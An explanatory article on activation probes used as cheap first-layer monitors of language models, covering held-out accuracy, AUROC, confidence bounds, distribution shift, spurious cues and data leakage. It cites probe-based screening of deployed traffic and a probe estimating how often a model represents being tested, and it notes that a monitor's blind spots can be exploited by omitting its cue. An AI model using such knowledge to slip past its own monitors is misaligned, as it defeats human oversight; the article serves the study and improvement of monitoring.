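# What held-out accuracy shows about a concept probe trained on a small question set

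## What is a concept probe, and how is its accuracy measured?

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to predict whether some concept is present. For example, it might predict whether a statement is true, whether a speaker is lying, or whether the conversation is a test. The AI company Anthropic used a probe to estimate how often its model Mythos internally represented that it was being tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimate was between 8% and 17% of the time.

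The idea comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image recognition. For each layer of a trained network, they fitted a separate linear classifier to identify the object in an image from that layer's activations alone. Fitting these probes did not change the network, and Alain and Bengio compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in it. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they measured. The measurements were meant to show researchers where in a network useful information becomes easy to extract.

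Probes are now also used to monitor language models that the public uses, because they cost less than other monitors. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the bill, whereas a probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that look for requests for help with cyber attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a roughly million-fold saving for probes that flag conversations where a model's output could do serious harm.

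A probe is usually the first check, with a slower one behind it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic to the company's model Claude and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the computing required. OpenAI announced a four-layer version in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, probes form the first layer, and a random 5% of what they let through gets further review (reinforcement-learning runs of frontier models, and internal traffic from the coding tool Codex, skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer). Most of what such a first layer wrongly clears is not checked again, so it is important to know what a probe's accuracy figure means.

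### Activations, layers and word positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from that token's previous vector and those of the tokens before it. The model uses the vector from the last layer to predict the next token. An *activation* is the vector at a given layer and token position.

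The statement "Tripoli is a city in Libya." has seven tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. A fairly small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation computes 7 × 32 = 224 activations for it, or about 900,000 numbers. A simple probe takes only one of the 224 activations as input, so its maker has to choose a token position and a layer.

The position is easier to choose. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that information in these models flows only forward. The activation over "Tripoli" therefore cannot reflect the later word "Libya" or whether the sentence is true, but the activations over "Libya" and the full stop can draw on everything earlier in the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both of these positions and found little difference. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) preferred the full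 stop because the activations over the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" bunched together whether they were true or false. For longer texts, many researchers average the activations over all positions, or score every position and combine the scores.

Researchers choose which layer to probe by trial and error, because no rule determines it. Early layers mostly represent the wording of the input, and the last layers mostly represent the next token. To narrow the search, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a false statement that places Chicago in Canada. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same sentence about Toronto, and checked whether the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". One group of activations that moved the answer was over the end of the statement, in the early-to-middle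 layers, and they fitted their probes there.

### Two ways to fit a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to train a truth probe. She has 500 short statements, half true and half false, and uses 400 of them for training. One true statement is "Tripoli is a city in Libya"; a false one might put Tripoli in Peru. The Tripoli statement comes from a collection of 6,084 sentences that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) put together in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Training on 400 statements is realistic, since the LessWrong report *How well do truth probes generalise* trained each of its probes on 400 questions.

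She runs each of the 400 statements through the model once. The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. From each run she saves one activation, always from the same layer and the last position, and labels it 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. She now has a table of 400 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels, and no longer needs the text.

The commonest way to get from this table to a probe is logistic regression. The probe has the form

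p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of 4,096 weights, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the statement is true. With activations of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5 would give 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the cut-off is 0.5, the verdict is "true". (Alain and Bengio's probes had many classes to choose from; this is the same formula for two.)

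Fitting means finding the w and b that minimize the cross-entropy loss, summed over the 400 rows. For a row with label y, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For a true statement, the loss is 0.01 if the probe gives it 0.99 and 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total. A computer adjusts w and b until no small change lowers the total. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.

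The other method needs no search. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

d = μ_true − μ_false

The result is the *difference-of-means* direction, which runs from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones. A new statement's score is d·h, and the probe classifies the statement as true if the score is above some cut-off, such as the midpoint between the two centres. Marks and Tegmark also pass the score through σ, which gives this probe the same form as the logistic probe.

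The two methods can give different directions from the same table. Suppose the activations also record city size, which has nothing to do with truth in these statements, and the direction for city size partly overlaps with the direction for truth. City size then adds noise to any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the noise, which helps classify similar statements but leaves w pointing somewhat away from the truth direction. City size averages out in the difference of means, so it doesn't tilt d. For test items that resemble the training items, Marks and Tegmark multiply d by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the numbers in the activations vary together), which tilts d in much the same way. They found the two approaches about equally accurate as classifiers.

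Some probes are more elaborate. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers, and Kramár and colleagues trained probes that learn which positions in a long prompt to weight most heavily. All of them are trained on activations and labels.

### Held-out accuracy and AUROC

The truth probe's accuracy on its 400 training statements provides almost no evidence. The probe has 4,096 weights and only 400 points to separate, and a linear classifier with more weights than points can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. Alain and Bengio warned that readings from such a probe would be meaningless.

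The other 100 statements are therefore kept for testing. The *question set* is the collection of labelled items, whether questions, statements or conversations, from which both training and test items come. A *random split* assigns each item to training or testing by chance, here 400 to training and 100 to testing. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of items not used in training that the probe classifies correctly, so a probe that gets 93 of the 100 right has a held-out accuracy of 93%. Researchers often set aside a third portion, the *validation set*, for choices such as the layer or the cut-off. In *What are They Thinking*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, using 70% of their items for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

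A *grouped split* divides a question set by group instead of at random, keeping all the items of a group on the same side. Azaria and Mitchell grouped items by subject, training on five subjects, such as animals and companies, and testing on the sixth. This was also a *transfer test*, which is any test on items from a source, subject or kind of case absent from training.

Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Say three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is four out of six, because the true statement at 0.4 and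 the false one at 0.6 are misclassified. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

AUROC is also more informative than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. One of the sets in the LessWrong post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues. A classifier that labeled every dialogue deceptive would have an accuracy of 71% but an AUROC of 0.5.

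Neither number is quite enough to judge a monitor, because the operator has to choose a cut-off and accept the false alarms it produces. McKenzie and colleagues chose a probe design whose AUROC averaged more than 0.95 on their development data. But when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%.

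### Where the questions come from

Checkervarty (2026) notes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled examples are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor. For example, nobody has a large archive of real, reliably labelled conversations in which a model deceived its user. The usual approach is therefore to have a language model write the examples. Checkervarty's experiments used between 10 and 590 training conversations per probe. Some machine-written sets are much larger (Abdelwahab and colleagues had more than 8,000 items for each concept), but many are small.

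A question set contains traces of how it was made, and four terms help distinguish them. The collection that the Tripoli statement comes from has an example of each.

The *generator* is the person, team, script or language model that wrote the items. For most subjects, Azaria and Mitchell filled in sentences from tables of facts and made the false versions by using the value from another row. For general science, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each.

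A *template* is the fixed wording or layout that the content goes into, such as "[City] is a city in [country]." Marks and Tegmark used a different template for the same sort of fact, "The city of [city] is in [country]."

*Period* means the time when an item was written or the time its facts describe. The statements about companies, such as where Meta has its headquarters, are based on a 2022 Forbes list, and some of them will stop being true.

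An item's *source* is the combination of its generator, template and period. In a question set from a single source, the training and held-out statements share all three.

A *cue* is a feature that goes with the label in a given question set but is not the concept. In the Tripoli example, the obvious candidate is association. "Tripoli" and "Libya" often occur together in ordinary text, while "Tripoli" and "Peru" hardly ever do, so a language model assigns higher probability to the true statements. For their city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log of the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. Unlike city size, association does not average out, because the true statements differ from the false ones in association as well as in truth. If the activations record both, the difference of means contains both. Logistic regression cannot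 separate them either, because its only information about truth is the labels, and association goes with those too.

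## What does a high held-out score establish?

### Why a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence

The truth probe has enough weights to fit its 400 training statements perfectly, even if the researcher had labelled them at random. This follows from Cover's theorem on how many ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points.

There are 2^p ways to divide p points into two classes. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that a flat boundary through the origin can produce exactly

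C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

of them. Here N is the number of dimensions, and the points have to be in *general position*, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The proof adds points one at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can also pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point in either class, and one division becomes two. If not, it stays one.

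A probe's constant b means the boundary need not pass through the origin, which counts as one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, p = 4 and N = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible divisions. The other two put one diagonal pair of corners in one class and the second pair in the other, and no straight line can separate the pairs.

When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and comes to 2^p, so every labelling is separable. The 400 statements in 4,096 dimensions are well inside this range, and so are 400 statements in the 5,120 dimensions of some larger models. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, put the capacity of such a classifier at two random points per weight. The researcher would need about 8,200 training statements before a random labelling had an even chance of defeating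 her probe. (The difference-of-means method doesn't search for a separating boundary, but it has a similar weakness, since each training statement pulls its own class's average towards itself.)

Cover also showed that with fewer training points than dimensions, a perfect fit implies nothing about the class of a new point, because some of the boundaries that separate the training points put the new point in one class and others put it in the other. His analysis assumes random labels, and he notes that it leaves out "bunching according to category". True statements may well bunch together in the activations, in which case 400 of them could be plenty, but the researcher can't tell from the training score whether they do.

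### What 194 out of 200 guarantees

A probe trained on coin-toss labels gets about half right on statements outside its training data. Held-out accuracy is therefore the first figure that counts as evidence. Suppose the researcher writes another 100 statements in the same way as the first 500, giving her 200 for testing, and the probe gets 194 of them (97%) right. Guessing would produce a score that high less than once in 10^49 attempts. Neither luck nor pure memorizing can explain it, so something in the activations must correlate with the labels in both the old and new statements.

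The 97% is an estimate of the probe's true accuracy, which is the share it would get right if the source went on producing statements forever. For m independent test items, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

Pr(|observed accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives the same limit in a more convenient form. With probability at least 1 − δ, held-out accuracy and true accuracy differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of held-out questions. With m = 200 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.096, so a held-out score of 97% implies a true accuracy of at least 87.4%, at 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a probe with 4,096 weights gets the same guarantee as one with three.

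Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval than necessary here, because the score of a probe that is nearly always right varies less from one test to the next than the inequality allows for. The exact calculation treats each test item as a toss of a biased coin and finds the error rates compatible with six errors in 200. A true error rate of 6.4% would produce six or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and a rate of 1.1% would produce six or more just as rarely. The exact 95% interval for the probe's accuracy is therefore about 93.6% to 98.9%.

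Many papers use the normal approximation instead, which gives 94.6% to 99.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests of this kind and found that at 100 questions the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. After a perfect score the method gives an interval of zero width, although by Langford's calculation a probe that gets 200 out of 200 could still have an error rate of up to 1.5%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be too wide, but the choice makes little difference for 194 out of 200, where the Wilson interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%.

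The guarantee requires the researcher to choose a probe before she sees its results on the test items. If she tries all 32 layers on the same 200 statements and reports the best, she has to allow for 32 chances of a lucky score, and the Hoeffding margin grows from 9.6 to 13.4 points. The guarantee also requires the test items to be independent draws from the source. Langford calls independence the "only unverifiable assumption" in his theory, and a question set built from a few facts or templates can easily violate it.

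### Why the guarantee stops at the source

Even when both requirements hold, the guarantee covers only new statements from the source of the test items. That source, P, might always use the template "[City] is a city in [country]," while the researcher wants to know how the probe will do on another source, Q. The labelling rule is the same for both, since a statement's truth doesn't depend on who wrote it.

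Let B be the set of all statements the probe gets wrong. Its error rate on P is the probability that P produces a statement in B, and its error rate on Q is the probability that Q does. The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of statements. B is one of those sets, so

|error on Q − error on P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

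If 90% of the questions drawn from Q used the old template and the rest used a new one, the distance between P and Q would be 0.1. A probe with a true accuracy of 97% on P would then have an accuracy of at least 87% on Q.

If Q only uses Marks and Tegmark's template, "The city of [city] is in [country]," then every statement from Q begins with "The city of" and no statement from P does, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value. The bound on the error rate on Q is then 103%, which is uninformative, even though both templates require the same knowledge of geography.

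Some probes keep their accuracy under changes that no guarantee covers, so an empty bound doesn't mean a probe will fail. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, trained on one model, ranked requests about as well on two models developed from it, although the relevant direction in the activations had turned by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes lost much of their advantage over a classifier that used only the words, and they flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A held-out score on data from the original source would not have shown in advance which of these changes the probes would stay accurate under.

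Domain adaptation is the general theory of this problem, and its standard reference is *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The paper's first theorem resembles the bound above, but it uses twice the total variation distance and adds a term for any difference between the two labelling rules. That term would matter for statements that can stop being true, such as those about company headquarters.

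Ben-David and colleagues consider total variation too strict, because it takes account of every possible set of statements, including sets that no probe's errors could form. They replace it with a distance d that depends only on where pairs of probes disagree. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, their main result is

error on Q ≤ error on P + d/2 + λ

where λ is the combined error, on P and Q together, of the best single probe for both. If λ is large, no probe of that kind works on both sources, and training on P alone was never going to produce one. If λ is small, a good probe exists, though training on P may not have found it.

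### Two probes that both score 97%

The association cue from the Tripoli example shows how training can miss the good probe. Suppose that this cue agrees with the label in 97% of the statements from the original source. A probe that detects only the cue labels every familiar pairing of names true and every unfamiliar one false, so it is right 97% of the time. Another probe detects truth, but random noise flips 3% of its verdicts, so it is also right 97% of the time.

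The cue would be useless on a source that only mentions obscure villages. None of the pairings are familiar and half of the statements are still true, so the cue agrees with the label only half the time. The cue could reverse on a source made up of popular misconceptions and surprising facts, because the familiar pairing there is usually false.

| How often the cue agrees with the label | Accuracy of the probe that reads the cue | Accuracy of the probe that reads the concept |
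|---|---|---|
| 97% (original source) | 97% | 97% |
| 50% (cue unrelated to the label) | 50% | 97% |
| 3% (cue reversed) | 3% | 97% |

A larger test set from the original source wouldn't help the researcher tell the two probes apart. With 20,000 statements she would know each probe's accuracy to within about a quarter of a point, but both would still score 97%. The probes differ on the statements in which the cue and the label disagree, about six in every 200. The first probe gets all of these wrong and the second gets nearly all of them right. But the researcher can only pick these statements out if she already suspects the cue.

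Ben-David and colleagues' bound is consistent with this collapse. A probe that read truth without noise would make no errors on either source, so λ is zero. That probe and the cue-reading probe disagree on 3% of the original statements and 50% of those about obscure villages. Half of d is at least the difference, 0.47, so the bound on the cue-reading probe's error rate on the new statements is at least 0.03 + 0.47 = 0.50, which is its actual error rate there.

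A probe's score can depend on both the concept and a cue. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that such a probe can still have a perfect AUROC. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N be defined the same way for the cue. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. The second probe gives every item with the concept a score of at least 1 and every item without it a score of at most α, so both probes rank the items perfectly and have an AUROC of 1. But with α = 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.95, the second probe classifies items correctly by a margin of 0.95 when concept and cue agree and only 0.05 when they conflict. A little noise in the activations would make it misclassify many of the conflicting items.

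Klein then measured how much such mixtures vary among probes with similar held-out scores. In one experiment the items were restaurant reviews, the concept was whether the reviewer liked the service, and the cue was whether the reviewer liked the food. Klein trained 70 probes, using different layers and fitting methods, on reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe had a held-out AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to it. Klein gave these probes pairs of reviews that differed only in the opinion of the food. Depending on the probe, the "service" score moved by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service. On reviews where the two opinions conflicted, probes within 0.01 of the best overall AUROC had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.69.

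The restaurant figures come from only 86 pairs of reviews, which two language models acting as judges accepted out of 210, and the size of the shift depends a good deal on which pairs are included. A larger experiment, with over 1,400 accepted pairs, tested probes that distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', and 65 probes on the same model were equivalent to the best. Changing only the subject's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations, depending on the probe. Across all of Klein's experiments, the correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity to the cue ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so choosing the probe with the highest score did not reliably produce one that ignored the cue.

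The cue doesn't have to be related to the concept outside the question set. In ordinary product reviews, writers refer to themselves in about two thirds of both negative and positive reviews. Klein selected training reviews so that self-reference went with negative opinions 90% of the time, and the resulting probes treated words like "I" and "my" as signs of a negative opinion. When Klein trained probes on reviews without the correlation, most of the effect disappeared. The same correlation with negation ("not", "never") had a much weaker effect, so a cue in the training data doesn't always affect a probe much. Klein concludes that a high AUROC is not reliable evidence that a score is free of a particular cue, and describes this conclusion as "narrower than 'probes are invalid'".

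### The case for the held-out score

The held-out score is still useful. A probe that can't sort new statements from its own source is unlikely to do better on statements from elsewhere, so a low score is a good reason to discard the probe, or at least the layer it reads. The test also takes little work. The researcher already has the labels and runs the model once per statement, whereas testing on a new source requires somebody to write and label a new question set.

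The score is also sufficient if the probe will only ever be used on items from the same source. For example, a company might draw a random sample from a week of conversations, pay people to label it, train a probe on half of the sample, test the probe on the other half, and then run it on the rest of that week's conversations. Here P and Q are the same, so the interval of 93.6% to 98.9% applies to the probe's accuracy on the remaining conversations. The company might not even care whether the probe detects the concept or a cue, because the cue is as reliable in those conversations as in the test.

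New items count as coming from the same source only if they also have the same proportion of positive items. Many question sets are half positive, while lies or attacks may appear in one in a thousand real conversations. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would include 100 positives. A probe that misclassifies 3% of positive items and 3% of negative ones would catch 97 of them and raise 2,997 false alarms. Its accuracy would still be 97%, but only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

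The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy. In the company's traffic, the probe that reads only the cue is wrong about every conversation in which the cue and the label disagree. For a lie detector, those would include every lie that lacks the usual signs of lying. If users found out what the cue was, they could deliberately leave it out, and the traffic would then no longer come from the source the company had tested.

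## When are held-out questions not independent of the training questions?

If a held-out statement has a near copy in the training set, it is not the independent draw that Langford's guarantee requires.

### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

Suppose the researcher wants a larger question set. She collects 1,000 claims about cities, half of them true, and writes each one in two wordings, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The city of Tripoli is in Libya." This gives her 2,000 statements with no repeated sentences, and a random split puts 1,600 of them into training and 400 into the test.

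Now take a probe that has picked up nothing about truth and has only memorized which claims had which label. With 4,096 weights and 1,600 statements, it has room to do so. For any held-out statement, there is a chance of about 80% that its twin, the other wording of the same claim, was in training. If the two wordings produce similar activations, the probe gives the held-out statement the label it memorized for the twin, which is correct. For the other 20% it can only guess. Its expected score is

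0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

or 90%. With a split grouped by claim, every test claim would be new, and the same probe would score 50%.

Extra paraphrases raise the memorizing probe's held-out accuracy further, to 98% with three wordings per claim and 99.9% with five, because it's very likely that at least one other wording of each held-out claim is in the training set. Asking a language model to reword existing items is an easy way to enlarge a small question set, so splitting paraphrases between the training and held-out sets is a realistic mistake.

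Most real probes presumably do some of both. If a probe is always right on statements whose twin was in training, and right on a share *a* of the claims that are new to it, its held-out accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2*a*. A reported 97% would then mean an accuracy of only 85% on new claims. The researcher can estimate *a* without retraining anything by measuring the probe's accuracy on the roughly 80 of her 400 held-out statements whose twin is also in the test set. The estimate is rough because those statements contain only about 40 different claims.

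Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, class this as a form of *leakage*, their term for a spurious relationship between inputs and labels that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. One of their examples is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had different images of the same patients in the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan allow an exception for claims about data with the same dependence structure. If a monitor's users mostly send rewordings of requests from its training set, then 90% is a fair estimate of the memorizing probe's accuracy on their requests.

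### When dependence pushes the score below chance

Dependence can also lower a score. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, asked whether language models represent combinations of features that they have no obvious use for. The XOR, or "exclusive or", of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. Marks took the city statements from *The Geometry of Truth* and their negations ("The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar"), 1,500 of each, and added "Alice:" to the start of half and "Bob:" to the start of the rest. One XOR was true when a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. Logistic probes trained on 80% of the statements classified the other 20% almost perfectly, even for arbitrary XORs like this one.

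As a control, Marks shuffled the weights of the model, LLaMA-2-13B, and retrained the probes. Some then scored below 50%. A reader asked how this could happen, since a probe with no useful information should score about 50%. With 600 held-out statements, random guessing would score below 46% only about one time in forty.

Marks concluded that the random split was enough to explain the low scores. Suppose the full set has ten statements that mention India, five true and five false, and two of them end up in the test set. If both are true, the training set has three true statements about India and five false ones, so a probe that relies only on the word "India" will label both test statements false and get both wrong. It also gets both wrong if both are false. If one is true and the other false, the training set is balanced and the probe can only guess. This happens five times in nine, so the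 probe's expected accuracy on these statements is 5/9 × 0.5, or about 28%.

Negations make the problem worse, because a statement and its negation have opposite labels. If the researcher splits the statements and their negations separately, a held-out statement's negation is in the training set 80% of the time. A probe that memorizes claims and ignores the word "not" would then get every claim it had memorized wrong and guess on the rest. It would score 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, compared with 90% for paraphrases.

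The question set was balanced because China has so many large cities that, as Marks explains, a probe might otherwise have learned to treat the word "China" as a sign of a true statement. But when a word appears equally often in true and false statements across the whole set, any surplus of true statements containing it in the training split leaves a surplus of false ones in the test split. One commenter suggested drawing both the training and test items from the full set with replacement, which would remove this mismatch but let some statements appear in both. Because the mismatch could cancel out a weak real signal, a score near 50% doesn't prove that a probe has no information about the concept.

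### How much information 500 test items contain

Shared templates also make the score less precise than it would be with the same number of independent items. In a test of 500 statements, with 100 in each of five templates, a probe that does poorly on one template will make many errors there, so the 500 results are not separate pieces of evidence.

The *within-template correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly a correct verdict on one item goes with a correct verdict on another item from the same template. It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if the probe gets each template either entirely right or entirely wrong. Let σ² be the variance of a single verdict, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The number of correct verdicts among 100 items then has a variance of 100σ², plus ρσ² for each of the 100 × 99 ordered pairs of items. The total is

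100σ² × (1 + 99ρ)

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a standard quantity in survey research. For clusters of m items, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Dividing 500 by 30.7 gives an *effective sample size* of about 16, which means the 500 statements provide about as much information as 16 independent ones would.

| Statements | Templates | Design effect at ρ = 0.3 | Effective sample size |
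|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 30.7 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 300.7 | 17 |
| 500 | 50 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 500 | 250 | 1.3 | 385 |

The 500 statements in five templates have an effective sample size of only 16. A perfect score on 16 independent items is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy as low as 79%. Writing ten times as many statements in the same five templates barely increases the effective sample size, while spreading the original 500 over 50 templates multiplies it by eight.

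This calculation assumes that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about templates in general. If she only cares about these five, the differences between them are part of what she is measuring, and she can ignore the design effect. Psychologists have argued over this choice for half a century. An experimenter might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people, find that they read the nouns faster, and run a statistical test that treats the people as a sample but the words as if they were the only ones in the language. The result could then fail for new words even if it holds for new people. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) credits his critique with a profound effect on how researchers analyse such experiments. A recent tutorial, *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects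 Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, still gives generalizing to new stimuli as the main reason to use mixed-effects models, which treat both people and words as samples.

Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* shows how large this mistake can be. In their simulations of experiments with no real effect, tests that treated only people, or only words, as a sample could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. But when the words differed little from each other, the corrected tests were very conservative and so would tend to miss real effects. Likewise, a researcher whose templates all behave alike would discard good evidence by counting her 500 statements as 16.

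So a lot depends on ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives figures for tests of language models, where questions also come in groups. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping made the *standard error* of a model's score (its typical sampling error) 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of this ratio, 3.5, which for groups of ten implies a correlation of 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. These figures are for language models' answers, not a probe's verdicts, but they make 0.3 look like a reasonable guess for ρ.

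A researcher can also estimate the uncertainty directly from her results, using the *clustered standard error* that Miller recommends:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, s_i is 1 if the verdict on item i is right and 0 if wrong, and s̄ is the overall score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If the probe gets 485 of 500 right (97%), the ordinary standard error is 0.76 points. If all 15 errors are in one template, the clustered standard error is 2.7 points, more than three times as large.

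With only five templates, though, the formula can give a badly wrong standard error, because five are too few to estimate how much accuracy varies between templates. If the 15 errors fell evenly, three to a template, the standard error would be about 0.03 points, which would imply that the probe's accuracy was known almost exactly. The usual interval of two standard errors either way also relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When the same five templates appear in training, the score may also be too high for new templates, and widening the interval doesn't correct for that.

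Many published scores have no error bars. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, criticizes the literature for largely treating evaluation scores as exact measurements.

### Choosing the layer on the test items

Choosing a probe by its results on the test items inflates its score, as well as widening the margin of error. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each of a model's 32 layers, and each probe has a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 test items, a probe's score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so if she reports only the best layer, she should expect a score of about 88%, even though no layer is better than any other.

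The real inflation is smaller, because each layer builds on the one before and probes on neighbouring layers tend to fail on the same statements. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). The best layer would score about 86% at r = 0.5 and about 83% at r = 0.9.

Other choices raise the figure further. If the researcher also tries two token positions and two fitting methods, she has 128 candidates, and the best of 128 independent ones would score about 90%. Picking the best of ten probes, as Levinstein and Herrmann did, can raise a score in the same way. A larger test reduces the problem, since with 1,000 independent items the best of 32 layers would score only about 83% even if r were zero. But the reduction depends on the effective sample size. With 500 statements in five templates, the standard deviation is about 10 points,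 compared with 1.8 for 500 independent items, so picking the best candidate inflates the score far more.

Choosing the layer on a validation set brings the expected test score back to 80%, but only if the validation items are independent of the test items. If one wording of a claim is in the validation set and the other is in the test set, a layer that happens to do well on that claim is both more likely to be chosen and likely to score higher on the test set.

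### How common leakage is

Leakage has affected many sciences that use machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that had found errors in a total of 294 papers, and every review had found leakage. They consider 294 a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers did not check the papers' code or data. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. The list records training and test items that were not independent for 11 of the 41 reviews, and features chosen using the test set for nine, which is the same fault as using the test set to choose a layer.

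We can't estimate how common the problem is from these numbers, because the list includes only reviews that found something wrong. It also doesn't cover language model probing. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews. For example, a neuroimaging review found problems in 18 of 122 papers, and a law review found them in 156 of 171.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression. They found leakage in all of the papers that made this claim, and the advantage disappeared when they corrected it. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Readers of a paper on probes have the same problem if it describes its split only as "80/20, random", because they can't tell whether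 the question set contained paraphrases or how many templates it used.

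## What happens when the wording or template changes?

Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes on a kind of sentence that was almost absent from the training data. They used LLaMA-30b, a model with 60 layers, and the statements that Azaria and Mitchell had collected, plus 10,000 more about capital cities. Like Azaria and Mitchell, they kept a whole subject out of training. Probes trained on animals, cities, companies and the other subjects classified 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. (Each figure is for the best of ten probes, so it is probably a little high.)

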